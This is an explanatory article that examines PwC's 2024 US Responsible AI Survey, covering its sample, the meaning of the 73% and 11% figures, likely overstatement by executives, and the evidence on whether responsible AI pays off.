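# PwC's 2024 US Responsible AI Survey

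## Who was surveyed and what they were asked

PwC's 2024 US Responsible AI Survey is a poll of 1,001 American executives about how their organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) and manage its risks. PwC, a large international accounting and consulting firm, ran the poll in April 2024 and published the results that August. The best-known result is that 11% of the executives reported having fully implemented a set of basic responsible-AI practices. How informative that figure is depends largely on who the executives were, what PwC asked them and what PwC had to gain from the subject.

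### Responsible AI, and PwC's stake in it

"Responsible AI" has no single agreed meaning. PwC (2024) defines it as "a set of practices that can help organizations unlock AI's transformative potential" while also addressing its risks. This definition covers making money from AI as well as preventing harm, which explains why some of the survey's questions are about competitive advantage. The September 2024 version of PwC's *Responsible AI* page adds that the practices should be consistent, transparent and accountable, and should keep AI systems in line with the organization's values and objectives. The definition includes no outside standard, such as a law or a list of forbidden uses. A later version of the page describes the practices as a way to create confidence in decisions by balancing the risks and rewards of AI.

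In September 2024, PwC's responsible AI services included assessing how mature a client's AI governance was, testing AI systems, supporting internal auditors, preparing clients for regulation and training staff. The page listing these services also invited readers to take PwC's responsible AI survey themselves and immediately receive a report comparing them with their peers, so the survey was a way to meet potential clients as well as a piece of research.

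The firm also had a financial interest in AI adoption in general. Around the time of the survey, PwC reported that its US firm was a year into a $1 billion investment in AI and was working on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) with 950 of its top 1,000 US consulting clients. It had also agreed to become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. In June 2025 it launched Assurance for AI, a paid service in which its staff give an independent opinion on a client's AI systems (PwC, 2025). PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes an "AI Risk Report" that the firm now offers and prepares under the standards of the American accountants' professional body.

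PwC earns fees both when companies adopt AI and when they worry that they have adopted it badly. A survey showing that most companies use AI but few have finished securing it benefits both lines of business. This commercial interest probably influenced which questions PwC asked and which results it put first. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want the method in detail.

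### The sample and the questions

PwC Research, the firm's market research unit, did the fieldwork. Of the 1,001 executives, 500 worked in business roles and 501 in technology roles. They came from public and private companies in six industries. Financial services supplied 24% of them and health 21%. Another 17% worked in technology, media or telecommunications, 14% in consumer markets, 13% in industrial products and 12% in energy, utilities or mining. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

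Financial services and health together make up almost half the sample. Both industries had strict rules on data and risk long before generative AI, so their executives may have had more established practices to build on than executives in other industries.

Every respondent worked for an organization that used AI or intended to. PwC does not define "executive" any further. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Firms Use Gen AI but Don't Analyze the Risks*, an article for finance managers, called the respondents "CFOs and CIOs", but PwC's description does not support this. A vice president of marketing or a director of data engineering might also have qualified.

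PwC prints the wording of most of its questions under its charts. It asked executives to describe their organization's current status in using AI and, separately, generative AI. It also asked them to rank their three main objectives for investing in responsible AI, say which of 12 possible benefits they had achieved or expected, and name their biggest challenges. The 11% result comes from a question about progress "in updating specific capabilities", also asked separately for AI and generative AI. The question covered 11 capabilities, meaning areas of practice, such as model testing or data governance, that a company adapts for AI. PwC also reports that 58% of respondents had completed a preliminary assessment of AI risks, but it does not print the question for that figure.

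### What PwC left out

PwC does not say how it recruited the executives, how many it approached, how many of those responded, whether it weighted the answers, or how large the companies were. It did not publish the full questionnaire either. The market research company EMARKETER published its own chart of the results in *Four in 10 executives cite risk management as a factor*, but the methodology note there only repeats the facts above. PwC mentions in-house online and telephone surveys of businesses on a general page about its research unit, but does not say which method it used for this survey.

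PwC has published more detail about its other surveys. Its *2024 Cloud and AI Business Survey* (2024) came from the same research unit a few weeks later and covered 1,030 US executives in the same six industries. PwC reports that this survey ran from June 4 to July 9 and that every respondent's company had at least $500 million in revenue. For its annual survey of chief executives, PwC publishes the distribution of company revenues (in one recent edition, 36% of the CEOs ran organizations with revenues of up to $100 million) and the share of companies that are privately owned. In another edition, PwC explains that it weighted the global figures by each country's or region's economic output.

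PwC does not say whether the April survey had a revenue floor like the one in the cloud survey. A bank with $500 million in revenue very likely has a risk department and a privacy officer, while a private manufacturer with 40 employees may have neither. "Fully implemented" would mean something much more modest at the manufacturer.

Without the recruitment details, readers also can't calculate a proper margin of error. The usual formula gives about three percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,001 people, but it assumes that everyone in the target population had a known chance of selection. If PwC drew its respondents from a panel of volunteers or from its own contacts, the error could be larger and could lean in one direction, and readers couldn't detect this from the published figures.

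### Why executives are not companies, and these companies are not the US economy

PwC's percentages are shares of executives. They would equal shares of companies only if each company had one respondent, who answered correctly for the whole company. PwC does not say whether it limited respondents to one per company. Big companies also have more executives than small ones, so a sample of executives tends to over-represent big companies. Jeffrey Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, points out in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that a random sample of workers likewise draws more heavily on large firms than a sample of firms does.

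Executives in one company can also disagree about its condition. The PwC partner George Korizis says it is not "unusual" for a chief executive and a chief technology officer to rate the same area of their company 14 points apart on PwC's later AI readiness test, which runs from 0 to 100 (*PwC announces AI Readiness Assessment to help drive AI transformation success*). The April 2024 sample was split almost evenly between business and technology roles, but PwC published only the pooled answers, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the two groups saw their companies differently.

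Asking executives still has some merit. Allen cites a 2026 working paper in which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior leaders are best placed to comment on their firm's use of AI. By comparison, about 10 to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses at the end of 2025 said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

How much the choice of respondents matters is clear from three surveys that Allen compares. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of US firms used AI. At almost the same time, a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta produced an estimate of 78%. The second figure is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, so a company with 10,000 employees counts a thousand times as much as one with 10. But even when every firm in the Atlanta sample counts equally, the figure is 69%. Allen attributes most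 of the gap between the two surveys to whom they reached and what they counted. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and such firms made up 90% of the Census sample but only 38% of the Atlanta one. Differences in the questions may account for some of the rest. (The third survey, of individuals, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI on the job.)

PwC's survey is even further from a cross-section of American business, because it excluded organizations with no plans for AI, which were the great majority in early 2024. Bonney, Breaux, Buffington and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, used Census data to estimate that AI use rose from 3.7% of US businesses in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, two months before PwC's fieldwork. They expected the rate to reach about 6.6% by early fall 2024. The Census question covered only AI used "in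 producing goods or services", so an office where staff drafted emails with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no.

In November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau widened its question about AI use to cover any business function. Even with this broader question, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, though 37% of those with at least 250 employees did. The rate was about 34% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. PwC's largest group of respondents came from financial services.

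PwC's results therefore apply to executives at organizations already committed to AI or moving toward it. PwC states this qualification, but it is easily lost when someone quotes a percentage on its own.

### How far the companies had got with AI

Among executives whose organizations used or intended to use AI, 13% said they were exploring it, 9% had it in limited use, 40% had deployed it only in systems that employees use for operational tasks, and 38% had deployed it in both employee and customer systems. The first two figures come from a Resourceful Finance Pro article that contains errors, such as reporting that 58% had *not* yet assessed their AI risks when PwC found that 58% had. However, the article's two deployment figures match PwC's text, and all four figures add up to 100%.

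For generative AI, PwC reports that 43% of the executives had deployed it in employee systems only and 35% in both employee and customer systems. If these answers also add up to 100%, about 22% were at the exploring or limited stage. The share reporting deployment beyond limited use was therefore 78% for both AI and generative AI, which is high for April 2024, less than a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT.

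These percentages reveal little about how extensively each company used AI. Executives apparently decided for themselves where "limited use" ended and deployment in employee systems began, so one whose company had given its staff a single tool for summarizing documents could have chosen the same answer as one whose company ran AI in every department. PwC's text describes the percentages as shares of the respondents who use or plan to use both kinds of AI, but the notes under its chart give bases of 865 executives for AI and 870 for generative AI. If the notes, which are more specific, are correct, the 40% is about 346 people, or 35% of the full sample.

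### The 73% figure

Readers can also use the two bases to check the survey's most misquoted number. PwC wrote that 73% of respondents "use or plan to use both traditional forms of AI and GenAI". Traditional AI is PwC's term for any AI that is not generative, such as a model that scores loan applications.

The check takes one step. All 1,001 respondents came from organizations that use or plan to use at least one of the two kinds. Adding the 865 who said yes for AI to the 870 who said yes for generative AI gives 1,735, which is more than 1,001 because the sum includes everyone who said yes to both questions twice. The excess is the size of that overlap:

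865 + 870 − 1,001 = 734

And 734 is 73.3% of 1,001. The rest of the sample follows by subtraction.

| What the organization uses or plans to use | Executives | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both traditional and generative AI | 734 | 73% |
| Traditional AI only | 131 | 13% |
| Generative AI only | 136 | 14% |

PwC published only the first of these shares. The match is too close to be a likely coincidence, so 73% is almost certainly the share using or planning to use both traditional and generative AI. In total, 870 of the 1,001 respondents (87%) use or plan to use generative AI, with or without traditional AI.

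The answers from the 136 executives in the last row are a little odd, because generative AI is a kind of AI, and anyone whose organization used it should also have said yes to the question about "artificial intelligence". Perhaps PwC showed respondents a definition that separated the two, or perhaps some executives made that distinction themselves. The wording under the chart does not make the reason clear.

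VentureBeat, a technology news site, and CDO Magazine's *Organizations Are Embracing GenAI but Hardly Assessing Risks* (2024) misreported the 73% as the share of respondents who used or planned to use generative AI. The correct share is 87%. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, wrote that 73% used or planned to use "AI, including generative AI". If that means AI of any kind, the correct figure is 100%, because PwC surveyed only people who used or planned to use AI.

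## What the 11 percent figure means

The 11% figure is harder to interpret than the 73% figure, though reporters misreported the 73% more often. PwC published the 11% with two other figures on companies' progress in managing AI risks, and the three describe very different amounts of work.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

In the survey, 58% of executives reported a completed preliminary assessment of AI risks. This is a modest piece of work that would normally mean listing the AI systems in use and what could go wrong with each. CFO Dive reported the result correctly, but Resourceful Finance Pro reversed it. VentureBeat and CDO Magazine wrote that 58% had started an assessment, although the figure excludes companies that had started one but not finished.

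PwC also found that at least 80% of the executives reported some progress on each of 11 capabilities. That is a low bar, because a company that had drafted a policy on testing AI models but had never tested one could reasonably have reported some progress.

If 80% had made progress on data governance, for example, and only 58% had completed a preliminary risk assessment, then at least 22% had begun adapting their data governance without completing that assessment. The minimum drops to about 11% if PwC calculated the 80% from only the 865 executives whose organizations used or planned to use traditional AI. Companies understandably start with the most readily available controls, but they may end up guarding against the wrong risks.

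Only 11% reported full implementation. What exactly they had implemented is less obvious than it sounds.

### The 11 capabilities

According to VentureBeat, PwC described its list as "a subset of capabilities organizations appear to be most commonly prioritizing today". Choosing popular capabilities probably raised the completion rates, since companies were already working on them. A company could also finish all 11 and still have gaps. For example, nothing on the list clearly covers letting customers contest an AI system's decision.

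Three of the capabilities concern people: upskilling, periodic training, and embedded AI risk specialists, who would typically work in the teams that build or buy AI instead of in a central compliance office. Another four are areas that many companies had in some form before they used AI. These are data privacy, cybersecurity, data governance (rules on who may use which data and for what), and third-party risk management (checking a company's suppliers, including those that sell it AI).

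The remaining four capabilities deal with AI systems directly. Model testing checks how a system behaves, usually before anyone relies on it, while monitoring and auditing continue after launch. Model management means tracking which models the company runs, who approved them and when to replace them. The last is specialized software for managing AI risks.

Executives could most easily misjudge the areas that predate AI, because a company may have had a privacy or security program for 20 years without adapting it to AI. PwC said, for example, that data governance now has to settle which internal data an AI model can reach. A badly protected salary spreadsheet might sit unnoticed on a shared drive for years, but an AI assistant that searches the drive could find it in seconds. PwC also warned that older cybersecurity methods may not protect a model from attacks such as model poisoning, in which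 someone tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. A firewall does little to stop bad data that comes from a trusted supplier. Similarly, privacy rules about who may look up a customer's record don't necessarily stop an employee from pasting that record into a public chatbot.

PwC's page included a chart of progress on each capability. Stored copies lack the chart's percentages, and the news coverage did not reproduce them, so there is no public record of which capabilities companies finished most often.

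### All 11 capabilities, or a typical one?

Without the chart, the 11% can plausibly be read in two ways. VentureBeat and CDO Magazine both wrote that 11% of respondents claimed to have implemented all 11 capabilities, and Tech Brew's *Companies are lagging on responsible AI safeguards, PwC report finds* (2024) described the result similarly. But PwC might instead have been summarizing the separate bars in its chart, meaning that about 11% of executives chose "fully implemented" for a typical capability. In that case, the share who had fully implemented all 11 capabilities would be at most 11% and possibly close to zero.

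The press reading has a surprising implication. Suppose that finishing one capability made a company no more or less likely to finish another, and that the same share of companies, *p*, had finished each one. The share that had finished all 11 would be *p* multiplied by itself 11 times:

*p*¹¹ = 0.11, so *p* ≈ 0.82

If each capability were finished independently of the others, each would have to be complete at about 82% of companies for 11% to have finished all 11. That conflicts with PwC's statement that few companies had finished key capabilities. If only half had finished each one, about one company in 2,000 would have finished all 11, and PwC would probably have found none in its sample.

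The press reading can be right only if the answers were strongly correlated, with the same executives repeatedly choosing "fully implemented". For example, if 11% of companies had finished everything and each of the others had a 20% chance of having finished any given capability, each bar in the chart would show about 29%, which is compatible with what PwC wrote.

Some of this correlation could be real. A bank with a large risk department might well run a single program that covers all 11 areas, while a company with one AI tool could get through the list quickly. But the questionnaire could also have produced the correlation. It asked about AI and generative AI separately, so some executives may have faced 22 ratings, and people who get tired of a long grid often give the same answer for every item. An executive who doesn't know the details may also rate each area based on a general impression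 that things are in good shape.

Another survey suggests that organizations that adopt some responsible AI practices tend to adopt many others, or at least report doing so. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), a government-sponsored survey by a market research firm, asked 413 people with influence over their organization's AI strategy which of 38 practices the organization had adopted. The average was about 12. If adopting one practice had been unrelated to adopting another, the top 8% of organizations would have averaged about 17, but they averaged 28. Even this top group had not adopted about a quarter of the practices. PwC's list was much shorter, but the Australian result still makes it a little hard to believe that 11% of PwC's respondents had finished everything on it.

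The press reading is still probably correct. VentureBeat quoted PwC as saying of the 11%, "We suspect many of these are overestimating progress." "These" seems to refer to a particular group of respondents, which would not exist if 11% were only a typical bar. VentureBeat and Tech Brew also interviewed PwC staff for their articles. It remains unclear whether the 11% applies to traditional AI, generative AI or both.

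### How far off the number could be

For a random sample of 1,001 people, the usual margin of error on a result of 11% is about two percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 9% to 13%. (The three points mentioned earlier apply to results near 50%, where the margin is widest.)

This margin covers only the chance that a random sample contains too many or too few companies of one kind. It doesn't account for the problems with PwC's sample or for inaccurate answers. If executives tend to overrate their companies, surveying 100,000 of them would make the margin of error tiny without reducing the bias.

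PwC had reason to suspect that respondents were overrating their companies. Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, its responsible AI lead, told Tech Brew that the survey's numbers "don't always match our experiences in working with organizations directly". She said companies sometimes assume that having cybersecurity, privacy or older risk management practices means they have a responsible AI program. An executive who makes this mistake is sincere and would probably give the same answer in an anonymous survey.

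Her evidence may not be representative, because companies that hire PwC for help with responsible AI may be further behind than average, or just more worried. PwC also sells assessments of AI governance, so it benefits if executives doubt their own judgment. Still, the mistake she describes is easy to make, and PwC's question about "updating" capabilities might not have prevented it.

Social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's organization look good, could add to the problem. Some of the executives in technology roles were presumably rating systems and controls they had helped set up.

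A survey by the accounting firm EY suggests that answers can depend heavily on the respondent's job. EY (2025) found that 18% of chief executives said their organization had strong controls for AI fairness and bias, compared with an average of 33% across senior executives. The figures for regulatory compliance were 14% and 29%. The other executives may have overrated controls that they ran themselves, or the chief executives may not have known what their staff had built. The comparison doesn't show which group was more accurate, but they can't both be right if they were describing similar companies.

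Even a little overstatement by companies can greatly inflate a figure as low as 11%. In an invented example, 43 of 1,000 companies have finished all 11 capabilities and say so. The other 957 have not, but 7% of them, or 67 companies, claim that they have. The survey would count 43 + 67 = 110 companies, or 11%. The true share would be about 4%, and most of the companies claiming to have finished would be wrong.

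Understatement would affect the result much less, because so few companies have finished. If one in ten of them denied having finished and nobody else overstated, the true share behind a reported 11% would be only about 12%. Overstatement would also change the 58% figure less. If 7% of the companies without a completed risk assessment claimed to have one, the true figure would be about 55%. Nobody knows the real rate of overstatement, so 4% is not a corrected estimate. But there are good reasons to think that most of the errors inflate the figure, and it would not take many of them for the true share to be half the reported 11%.

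### Claims and practices in Australia

The best way to measure overstatement would be to audit a sample of the companies and compare the findings with what the executives had said, which PwC did not do. A weaker test is to compare respondents' general claims about their AI with the specific practices they report, as Fifth Quadrant did with its survey from March and April 2024.

On average, 78% of respondents agreed with each of eight favorable statements about their organization's AI, but only 29% had adopted the practice Fifth Quadrant matched to it. For instance, 79% agreed that their leaders could be held accountable for the impact of their AI systems, but 27% had clearly assigned responsibility for using AI responsibly. While 73% said they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or results of their AI, only 30% had set up a way for the public to seek redress if an AI system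 harmed them.

These gaps are large, but some of them compare figures that don't match well. Fifth Quadrant compared the 84% who said their AI complied with privacy and security rules with the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems. A company that follows the rules and has found no vulnerabilities to report would count toward the gap without having exaggerated anything.

The following year, the gap between confidence and practice again depended heavily on the practice chosen. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), 58% of 418 respondents were highly confident in their organization's human control over AI. The report compared this with the 23% who had adopted specific oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points. The gap would have been 21 points if the report had instead used the 37% who had a way for people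 to intervene in AI decisions. On record-keeping, the gap was only 3 points, with 52% highly confident and 49% keeping comprehensive documentation of how they developed their AI.

In each survey, the same respondents rated their organization and reported its practices, and nobody checked whether those practices existed. The surveys therefore can't establish how many organizations were wrong about themselves. But in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, said that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly and that "in only 29 per cent of cases was this correct". He treated the 29% as a share of businesses, but it is the average adoption rate for eight example practices. Reading PwC's 11% as the share of companies with all 11 capabilities would be the same mistake if the figure is the typical rate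 for a single capability.

The Australian surveys support the narrower claim that people tend to give rosier answers to broad questions than to concrete ones. PwC asked about "model testing," which is more concrete than "our AI is safe" but much vaguer than asking whether the company has chosen a measure of fairness and tested its systems against it. So the overstatement in PwC's survey could well be smaller than the 49-point gap in Australia.

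Some organizations rate themselves more modestly. Fifth Quadrant later put a version of its index online so that organizations could score themselves and receive a private report. *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that the nearly 250 organizations that used it rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Their reported practices scored 44 out of 100, and Fifth Quadrant concluded that they were "not overstating their progress". That is a bit generous, since the two numbers come from different scales. But respondents to the 2025 survey had an almost identical practice score of 43 and rated their capability to build responsible AI at 7.4 out of 10. The questions differed slightly, and organizations that seek out such a tool may be unusually candid. Still, people are probably harder on their own company when they want to learn something from the answer.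 PwC's respondents were answering someone else's survey, so they probably rated themselves more like the 2025 respondents.

### When unfinished is good enough

Some of the 89% that did not report full implementation may have done about as much as they needed to. A company that uses AI only to summarize its own meetings, for example, has little need for embedded risk specialists or dedicated risk software. In its guidance on measuring the value of AI, PwC recommends matching controls to the risk of each use, and warns that "a heavy blanketed approach can unnecessarily slow development of low-risk use cases".

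Australian organizations seem to put more effort into responsible AI when their uses of AI are riskier. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), those with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, scored 58 out of 100 on responsible-AI practices, compared with 34 for those with very low-risk uses. Risk may not explain the whole difference, because larger and more experienced organizations also had higher scores. Even 58 is a modest score, especially since the scale gives half credit for practices an organization only plans to adopt.

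"Fully implemented" is also hard to apply to work that never ends. PwC called managing AI risks "an ongoing commitment", as CFO Dive reported. A careful executive who agreed might never choose the top answer, while a less careful one might choose it as soon as the policy was written. The 11% could therefore include some companies with weaker practices than those that reported only partial progress.

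The 11 percent figure also comes from fieldwork in April 2024, while companies were expanding their use of generative AI. Jenn Kosar, PwC's US AI assurance leader, told VentureBeat in August that six months earlier it would have been acceptable to start some AI projects without a responsible-AI strategy, because they were internal and limited to small teams. She thought this was no longer true now that companies were adopting generative AI on a large scale.

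These are good excuses for some of the unfinished companies, but probably not for all of them. Even if everyone who reported full implementation belonged to the 38% with AI in both employee and customer systems, about 27% would have had AI in customer systems without having finished the basic practices. Some of those systems may have been low-risk, such as ones that only gave out store opening hours. But almost half of PwC's sample worked in financial services and health, where a mistake by a customer-facing system can keep someone from getting a loan or delay their treatment.

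## Why companies invest in responsible AI and what holds them back

PwC's 2024 US Responsible AI Survey asked executives about their objectives and obstacles in "investing in or planning to invest" in responsible AI, but the report gives no budgets, growth rates or dates. An executive whose company already had a $20 million program could have given the same answers as one who hoped to hire somebody next year. A later McKinsey survey did ask about spending and linked it to maturity.

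### Objectives, benefits and obstacles

The percentages come from three questions that PwC counted in different ways.

| What PwC counted | Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives ranked in the top three | Competitive differentiation | 46% |
| | Risk management | 44% |
| | Trust with external stakeholders | 39% |
| | Value creation | 39% |
| | Regulatory compliance | 39% |
| Benefits already measurable | Customer experience | 41% |
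| | Cybersecurity and risk management | 40% |
| | Innovation | 39% |
| | Transparency | 37% |
| | Coordinated management of AI | 37% |
| Obstacles ranked first | Difficulty quantifying risk mitigation | 29% |
| | Not a budgetary priority | 15% |
| | Leadership unclear on value | 15% |

Executives chose competitive differentiation most often, but its two-point lead over risk management is smaller than the margin of error would be even for a proper random sample, so the two are effectively tied. An example of differentiation would be a software company winning a hospital's business because its AI passes the hospital's privacy review. The number of executives who chose differentiation is more surprising than its narrow lead, since companies often treat risk controls as an expense. Golbin Blumenfeld, PwC's responsible AI lead, told Tech Brew that business leaders saw less conflict between responsible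 AI and keeping up in the AI race than she might have expected.

Executives may also cite differentiation because it reflects well on their companies. Golbin Blumenfeld said that interest in responsible AI had historically come from negative news coverage, but few executives would list reacting to a competitor's troubles as a strategic objective.

The benefits are the five most common of the 12 PwC asked about. Resourceful Finance Pro published the percentages as if they were for the benefits of AI itself, but PwC had asked about responsible AI practices. Companies may also have trouble separating the benefits of AI from those of responsible AI practices.

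The obstacle percentages count only each executive's first choice, so more than 29% of the executives may have had trouble quantifying risk mitigation. That trouble could also partly explain the two answers at 15%, because leaders who have never seen a figure for the value of responsible AI are unlikely to budget for it.

### Who had measured what

About 40% of executives claimed measurable benefits from responsible AI, yet the most common complaint, which 29% ranked first, was about quantification. If PwC calculated both results from the full sample, these could be entirely different people, since the 29% and the 41% who reported better customer experience add up to only 70%.

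The complaint concerns only the value of reducing risk. A company can know that its customers are happier even if it doesn't know how many lawsuits it has prevented.

The result least consistent with the others is that 40% of executives reported measurable gains in cybersecurity and risk management. Some were probably counting work done, such as models tested or security holes fixed. Those are real measurements, but they don't show how much money the work saved. Other executives may have used "measurable" loosely.

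Even a rise in customer-experience scores is hard to attribute to responsible AI. Suppose an insurer launches a claims chatbot with careful testing and human review, and customer satisfaction rises by six points. The chatbot might have raised satisfaction just as much without those safeguards. To find out, the insurer would have to give some customers a version without the safeguards, which it would be reluctant to do.

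Companies sometimes see the benefit before launch. *The AI trust dividend*, a 2026 PwC paper by Bates and Henderson, describes a UK bank that tested over 1,400 outputs from an AI assistant for its staff. After the bank and PwC refined the prompts and made other improvements, the assistant's accuracy on complex tasks rose from 40% to 85%. PwC is describing its own work for one client, but the bank could measure the improvement without waiting for something to go wrong.

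### Why avoided losses are harder

The usual way to value a safeguard is through expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $5 million:

0.04 × $5,000,000 = $200,000 a year

Safeguards that halve the chance to 2% would save the company $100,000 a year on average, so they are worth buying at $60,000 a year.

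But the $100,000 never appears in the accounts. In almost every year the company pays $60,000 for safeguards and has no failure. Without them, it would still have about a two in three chance of going ten years without a failure. PwC's report used the phrase "dodged a bullet" in discussing this problem.

So one company can't learn much from its own record. A researcher would need to follow about 1,100 companies with the safeguards and 1,100 without for a year to have a good chance of detecting the drop from 4% to 2% by the usual statistical standards. By contrast, a large company could detect a five-point change in customer satisfaction by surveying a few thousand customers.

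Better public data would help, but companies rarely publicize their failures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The cost of a failure is uncertain too. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found damage to the company's reputation in almost 90% of incidents. Counting only public failures inflates that share, and reputational damage is hard to express in dollars. Stock prices give a rough estimate. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss of 21% after an AI incident, relative to the return investors would otherwise have expected, in a sample of five firms.

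Small changes in these guesses can reverse the conclusion. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) gives a "toy" example of a company with $100 million in revenue that spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks and so avoids a $6 million fine. The fine is 6% of revenue, a rate taken from the draft EU AI Act. It would come a year later, so the paper discounts it to $5.4 million, for a return of 440%.

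The example assumes that the company would certainly have had to pay this fine. If the chance were 10%, the expected saving would be $540,000 and the company would lose almost half its investment. It would need a chance of about 19% to break even. Bevilacqua and colleagues also want companies to count gains in reputation, and skills that make later projects cheaper or easier. These are reasonable things to include, though they are even harder to price than a fine. (Three of the five authors worked at IBM, which makes software for managing AI risks.)

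### What PwC recommends

PwC's 2024 report ended with six recommendations, including putting a single executive in charge of responsible AI and focusing on return on investment. That executive would be responsible for requesting funding and explaining what it was for, which would at least address the two obstacles each cited by 15% of respondents, but avoided losses would be no easier to count.

A year later, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) gave more specific advice in *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*. They wrote that the owner could be a technology, operations, security or risk chief, as long as that person can bring the business units together. They also recommended considering risk when choosing AI projects, reusing the same procedures for each new system, automating some of the paperwork, and telling employees, customers, regulators and investors how the company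 governs its AI.

Some responsible AI work could pay for itself even if it prevents no incidents. One financial services company put its AI projects through both its normal product process and a separate AI review, which caused confusion and delays. Development sped up after the company merged the two. A company can compare project times before and after such a change, so the return from faster development is probably easier to measure than the return from avoided fines.

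### PwC's simulation

In the same article, PwC tries to quantify the effects of responsible AI. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues built a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities such as trust, AI use and revenue affect one another over time. They ran it through tens of thousands of scenarios rather than measuring the results of real companies.

The model compares two groups of imaginary companies over five years. One group spends just enough to comply with the rules of its industry. The other spends an additional 10% of its AI budget on a fuller responsible-AI program. In the simulation, the second group had:

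- up to 50% fewer AI incidents, or about a third fewer in US financial services, where the rules already require more
- valuations up to 4% higher and revenues up to 3.5% higher
- a faster recovery after an incident, regaining 90% of its earlier value in seven weeks instead of 25

According to the article, the results "may be directional rather than exact", but even the direction depends on what went into the model. One of its 22 variables is how effective responsible AI is, so the benefit is at least partly an assumption. The article names only some of the variables and gives no equations, so outsiders can't check how much of the result follows from that assumption.

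The incident rate is also largely a guess. PwC divided the 233 incidents reported to a public database in 2024 by about one million organizations using AI, which gives roughly 0.02%. It then assumed that the database captures only one in ten publicized incidents, and that unpublicized incidents are ten times as common as publicized ones. Together, these assumptions multiply the rate by 100, to 2% a year. If each factor were three instead of ten, the rate would be about 0.2%.

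The incident rate may not matter much to the headline result. At 2% a year, about one company in ten would have an incident within five years. In the simulation, a company without a full program that has an incident permanently loses between 5% and 10% of its value. Averaged over all companies without a full program, the loss is about 1% or less. So even a program that prevented every incident would add only around 1% to the average company's value, well short of the headline 4%.

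Most of the 4% must therefore come from what PwC calls a "trust halo", the extra value that responsible companies gain even when no incident occurs. The idea is plausible, since employees use tools they trust and customers may prefer a careful company. But PwC supports it mainly with a correlation from its own research, in which trust accounted for 31% of the variation in performance among companies. This doesn't establish that trust caused the performance, since customers may also trust a company because it performs well.

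### Does good governance pay?

PwC also has some evidence from real companies. *PwC's AI performance study* (Atkinson, Koops and Wood, 2026) surveyed 1,217 senior executives worldwide and found that the companies earning the most from AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to use a documented responsible-AI framework. However, these companies also invested 2.5 times as much of their revenue in AI and were 1.7 times as likely to have good data for their main AI projects. A well-run company with money to spend would probably do all of these things, and its AI might have been just as profitable without the framework. Companies could also have succeeded first and then used the money to pay for governance.

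The same problem affects a figure that Bates and Henderson use to show that trust has an economic impact. Public companies with the fewest trust concerns returned nine percentage points more to shareholders over a year than those with the most. A company with a scandal or a failed product launch would have both poor returns and many trust concerns, whatever it had done about AI.

Researchers outside PwC have found more persuasive evidence, though it concerns corporate responsibility in general. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared the returns of US stocks outside the technology sector after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release. Over about two weeks, companies with low ratings returned four percentage points less than those with high ratings. The gap was larger among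 companies more exposed to AI, and the ratings for privacy and data security had the strongest link to returns. If the ratings merely identified well-run companies, exposure to AI shouldn't have mattered so much.

Among companies highly exposed to AI, however, buying the stocks rated low for responsibility and betting against those rated high gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward investors demand for holding riskier stocks. If they are right, good risk management lowers a company's cost of raising money. Another possible explanation is that investors overreacted at first.

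Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, found a similar pattern among Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2023. Companies with patents for AI designed around human needs and ethical safeguards had smaller stock price swings, excluding movements of the whole market. The finding held when the researchers compared otherwise similar companies. But patents only show what a company has invented, and it may govern its everyday use of AI differently.

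None of these studies tests the 4% premium, which PwC also uses in its marketing. The firm's responsible AI services page links to the simulation with the claim that "PwC research shows" companies "could achieve higher valuations and revenues". The claim does not mention that the companies were imaginary. PwC's commercial interest matters more here than in the survey because PwC chose the model's assumptions, whereas executives supplied the survey's answers.

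A stronger business case would still leave out some of the harm responsible AI is supposed to prevent. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets bore that loss, and Google's parent company did not list this type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. Across all the incidents, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. A company that follows PwC's advice to focus on return on investment has little financial reason to prevent such harms unless regulators, courts or customers make it pay for them.

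## How the results compare with other surveys

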